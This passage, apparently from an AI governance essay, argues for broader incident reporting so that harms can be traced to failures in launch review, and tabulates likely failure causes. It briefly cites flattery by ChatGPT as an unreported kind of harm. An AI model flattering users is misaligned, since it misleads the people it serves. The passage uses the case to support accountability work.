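Incident reports would make the other records much more useful, because an outsider could start from a known harm and work back to the decision. The state laws require reports only of critical safety incidents, so flattery in ChatGPT or unwanted pictures of Instagram users would probably not qualify. With a wider duty to report, the launch record would usually show where the review had failed:

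| What the launch record shows | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| No approval | The team got around the gate |
| An approval, but no test for this risk | A requirement was missing |
| A passed test for this risk | The test measured the risk badly |
| A failed test and a waiver | An executive accepted the risk |
| A failed test and no waiver | Someone overrode the requirement without recording it |

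The company and its auditor could keep the full records confidential and publish only the number of incidents in each row. A company with 20 incidents in the second row needs new requirements, but if the 20 are in the last row, it needs a rule that its managers cannot approve a launch by themselves.
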